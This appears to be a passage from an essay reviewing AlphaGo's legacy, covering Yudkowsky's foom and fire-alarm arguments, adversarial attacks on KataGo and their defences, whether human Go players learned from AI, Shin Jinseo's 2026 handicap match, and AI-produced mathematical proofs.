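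Yudkowsky wrote again after Game 2, arguing in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that if a professional preferred one move and AlphaGo played another, people should conclude that the professional was wrong. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to beating the stock market by looking at a price chart. He also thought the even-looking games illustrated a danger, because someone facing a smarter opponent may not know that anything is wrong until the end. He didn't claim that AlphaGo was hiding its strength, since it probably had no model of humans.

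Then Lee won Game 4. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the result had "at least partially invalidated" it, and he settled on describing AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs". The correction was necessary because Kim Myungwan had found the right answer to Move 78 during live commentary, which showed that a human could sometimes see AlphaGo's errors unaided.

Yudkowsky and Koch also disagreed about why AlphaGo had improved so fast. Koch saw no new insight, while Yudkowsky thought a "big insight" had let one company leap past everyone else. Each has a point, since neural networks, self-play and Monte Carlo tree search all existed before AlphaGo, but nobody had combined them so effectively in Go.

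In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and became superhuman after three days of self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky used it to reopen an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a sudden leap in which one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies to prevent this. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result, and that a single lab had done this with a simpler design than before.

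Hanson wasn't persuaded, because he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool that outperforms people, like the methods for sorting lists that computer scientists had long had. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so adding another is weak evidence about a system that would have to do everything in the economy. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without human expertise in Go, but it didn't show how many other activities are enough like Go for the same approach to work.

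The same month, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) directly addressed the question of turning points. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when two actors beside them pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish, and says a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

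He asked whether AlphaGo was a sign that AGI was ten years away or less. He thought its methods were much more general than Deep Blue's, which made it better evidence of progress. But people could still argue that Go had merely turned out to be easier than expected, and he admitted that he didn't know how reliable a sign AlphaGo was. So even if Metz is right that the match made the public notice AI, people could still disagree about whether it was a reason to act.

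## Has the decade since borne that reading out?

Metz's account of the match implied that machines had passed the best humans at Go, that people would learn from them, and that DeepMind's methods would be useful outside games. There is now a good deal of evidence on all three.

### Are machines better than people at Go?

In March 2016 people could still argue about this, since Lee had won a game and Ke Jie was ranked above him. In May 2017 Ke played an improved AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, and lost all three games. The same version had already won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, including three against Ke. His half-point loss in the first Wuzhen game doesn't show that he came close to winning, because AlphaGo ignored the margin. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's estimates, but Ke resigned at move 155.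 DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was stronger still, beating the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. *Nature* had received DeepMind's paper on it before the games in Wuzhen. A program's results against other versions of itself can exaggerate how much better it would do against people, but a 100–0 score leaves little doubt which version was stronger.

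So machines are far better than people at ordinary Go, but they can also lose badly to opponents that hardly play Go at all. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, because normal self-play would have taught it to beat a player like itself. It learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies when it searched ahead. The training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

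The first version won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it, and KataGo doesn't react until it is too late.

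This "cyclic" attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. Visits are roughly the number of positions a program looks at before each move. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the time. The attacking program loses to amateurs, and human experts can learn the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

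Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had used the first since December 2022, starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, in case the usual design caused the vulnerability.

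The two kinds of extra training largely protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on. But neither they nor the new type of network held up against attackers trained afterwards:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions (network from December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (network from December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
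| Practice positions (network from May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The defences mostly brought attackers' win rates below the original 97 per cent, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the defender searched more. But that attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

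These failures are stranger than AlphaGo's mistake after Move 78. An eight-dan professional had also missed the right reply to that move, but Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer has suggested that the networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which breaks down for large rings. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never need to explore such positions.

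Nobody outside DeepMind could run these tests on the AlphaGo that played in Seoul, and it had learned partly from human games, so it may have had different weaknesses. Still, the results count against Metz's claim that Move 37 "proved it understands", because they show that a program can play far better than any professional and still misjudge something a beginner can grasp.

### Have people learned from the machines?

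Metz's first evidence was Fan Hui's rise from 633rd to around 300th in the world rankings. This is weak evidence because Fan is only one player, and he was helping DeepMind at the time, so he had access to AlphaGo that no other professional had. A few good results can also move a player a long way in the middle of the rankings, where many players have similar ratings.

Strong open-source programs became widely available from 2017, so researchers could then study professionals in general. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in the journal PNAS in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's preferred move. The gap narrowed after superhuman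 programs arrived. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and those new moves were good more often than before.

TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), and thinks the paper's own data point to a minimal effect on human performance.

Whoever is right about the size of the effect, the study compares professionals before and after AI, with no comparison group that carried on without it. It also uses a Go program to judge the moves, so a player who memorises a program's favourite openings will score well on them even if they play no better in unfamiliar positions. New moves that professionals copied from a program would also count as novel, at least the first time. The study is therefore decent evidence that professionals now play more like the programs,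 but weaker evidence that they have become better at working things out for themselves.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) takes the more hopeful side and looks at something more specific than move quality. It measures the "tension" in a position by trying extra moves and checking how much they change KataGo's forecast of who will own each part of the board. The paper sensibly repeats the measurement with different amounts of search, but it still relies on KataGo, so the problem with the yardstick remains.

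### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in a television studio in Seoul. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course about the match, describes its purpose as showing that people can learn to play better with AI's help, but also states that they can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin therefore started each game with two black stones already on the board.

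He also had much more time than KataGo. The fullest account, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026), says he had five hours per game plus a final 30-second period, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, and a one-dan professional placed its stones.

| Game | Winner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (17 July) | KataGo | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
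| 2 | Shin | 4.5 points |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin | 11.5 points, after 221 moves |

KataGo's unexpected opening play unsettled Shin in the first game, which he lost. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, treated that defeat as another failure by the best human to get past AI. Shin recovered, and in the last game he avoided fighting and built up territory along the top and in the centre. An AI estimate of his winning chances never fell below 99 per cent during the three hours and 20 minutes of play. This sounds like ordinary, careful Go with a head start, not a cyclic attack.

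One of Go Magic's students used a program to calculate that the two-stone handicap was worth about 19 points. If that is roughly right, KataGo won back some of the deficit even in the games it lost, although Shin may have given up points to protect his lead. Before AlphaGo, the best programs needed four or five stones to beat nine-dan professionals. Now the best professional needs about two, along with a lot of extra time, to beat a program running on four graphics cards.

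Some of the coverage obscured this. PC Gamer's September 2026 headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap, and the article's "3-hour match" was only the last of three games. The article also says that on 21 July Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo. This is wrong because he had already won the second game, and human experts had beaten KataGo years earlier with the cyclic attack. The Korean headline on the fullest account does mention the two-stone handicap.

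The match doesn't prove that people have learned from AI, because it can't show how strong Shin would have been without it. Shin is known for studying with AI, and he became the first professional to win two official games in a row against a modern KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The nearest comparison is Lee Sedol's last match, in December 2019, against the Korean program HanDol. Lee won one of two games with a two-stone handicap and lost the game without a handicap. But HanDol and the KataGo of 2026 are different programs, so the results are weak evidence of whether Shin is the better player.

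### What Lee Sedol made of it

Lee had announced his retirement a month before he played HanDol, saying that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". *"나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"* (연, 2026), an August 2026 interview, reports a fuller explanation. Lee said he had learned Go as an art, in which there should be no right answers, but players now study with what amounts to an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others, and saw no way to do that if his job was to understand and follow AI. He called himself perhaps the first person to lose his job to it. He said he would still play AlphaGo again, and that he regrets only knowing so little about AI and preparing so badly.

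Lee doesn't deny that people have learned from AI. At a conference in Seoul in September, he said the difference between Shin and himself was like heaven and earth, and that he would now need a handicap against Shin, which he attributed to AI. According to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), Lee thinks a player who understands about three out of every ten AI moves can be among the best. He added that after years of study, players have begun to play a human style of Go again, starting from the programs' new patterns.

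In a July lecture, reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), Lee said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players make better use of it. This may seem surprising, since anyone with a decent computer can now learn from a strong program for free.

Lee is 43 and has been retired for nearly seven years, which confounds his comparison with Shin. His broader claim is about other players, and he knows the professional world well, but the claim would need ratings data to support it. If he is right, Metz's "evolve together" fits a few top players much better than professionals in general. The phrase also doesn't fit Lee, who stopped playing.

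### Did the methods carry over to science?

AlphaGo has technical descendants, but not every DeepMind system with "Alpha" in its name is one. Dean traces a main line in which DeepMind gradually removed whatever was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero was the first step, AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero (2020) learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules.

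She then lists practical uses. MuZero's approach made a part of YouTube's video compression about 4 per cent better, and it did about as much for the way programs use memory on a chip. Versions built for one particular problem brought improvements of 5 to 30 per cent:

- AlphaChip arranges the components of computer chips.
- AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices.
- AlphaDev looks for faster sorting and hashing routines.
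- AlphaProof proves olympiad mathematics problems.

These percentages measure different things, so they can't rank the projects, but the methods clearly carried over. As in Go, a program can try a step in these problems, and a computer can check or score the result. AlphaProof's proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it, much like a win or a loss in Go. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and it's a narrower success than "solving intelligence".

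Dean doesn't think AlphaFold, AlphaCode or AlphaEvolve inherited their ideas from AlphaGo, despite the names. AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific success, predicts the shapes of proteins and came mostly from a different method.

### Are the proofs of 2026 like Move 37?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and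 called it "some alien craziness".

This is very close to how Fan and others talked about Move 37. In both cases an expert looked at something a machine had produced, found it foreign, and then had to accept that it worked. Moshkovitz also writes that there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Aaronson guesses that Moshkovitz feels every emotion at once about seeing a machine reach a goal of her career. That recalls Lee, though she can at least feel vindicated that the conjecture was true.

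The comparison has limits. Professionals could say on the day what Move 37 did on the board, but its quality was disputed. By contrast, the proof checker Lean had verified the Unique Games proof, but according to Aaronson, hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 proofs a day after their release. The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which is too long for anyone to study as closely as Fan studied a single move.

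Bad writing may also explain some of the strangeness. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and scattered key claims. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most or all of the papers were hard even for experts to follow. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to understand the proofs eventually and write enlightening versions of them. Go players similarly came to see Move 37 as a strong move once they had studied it and had better programs to check it with.
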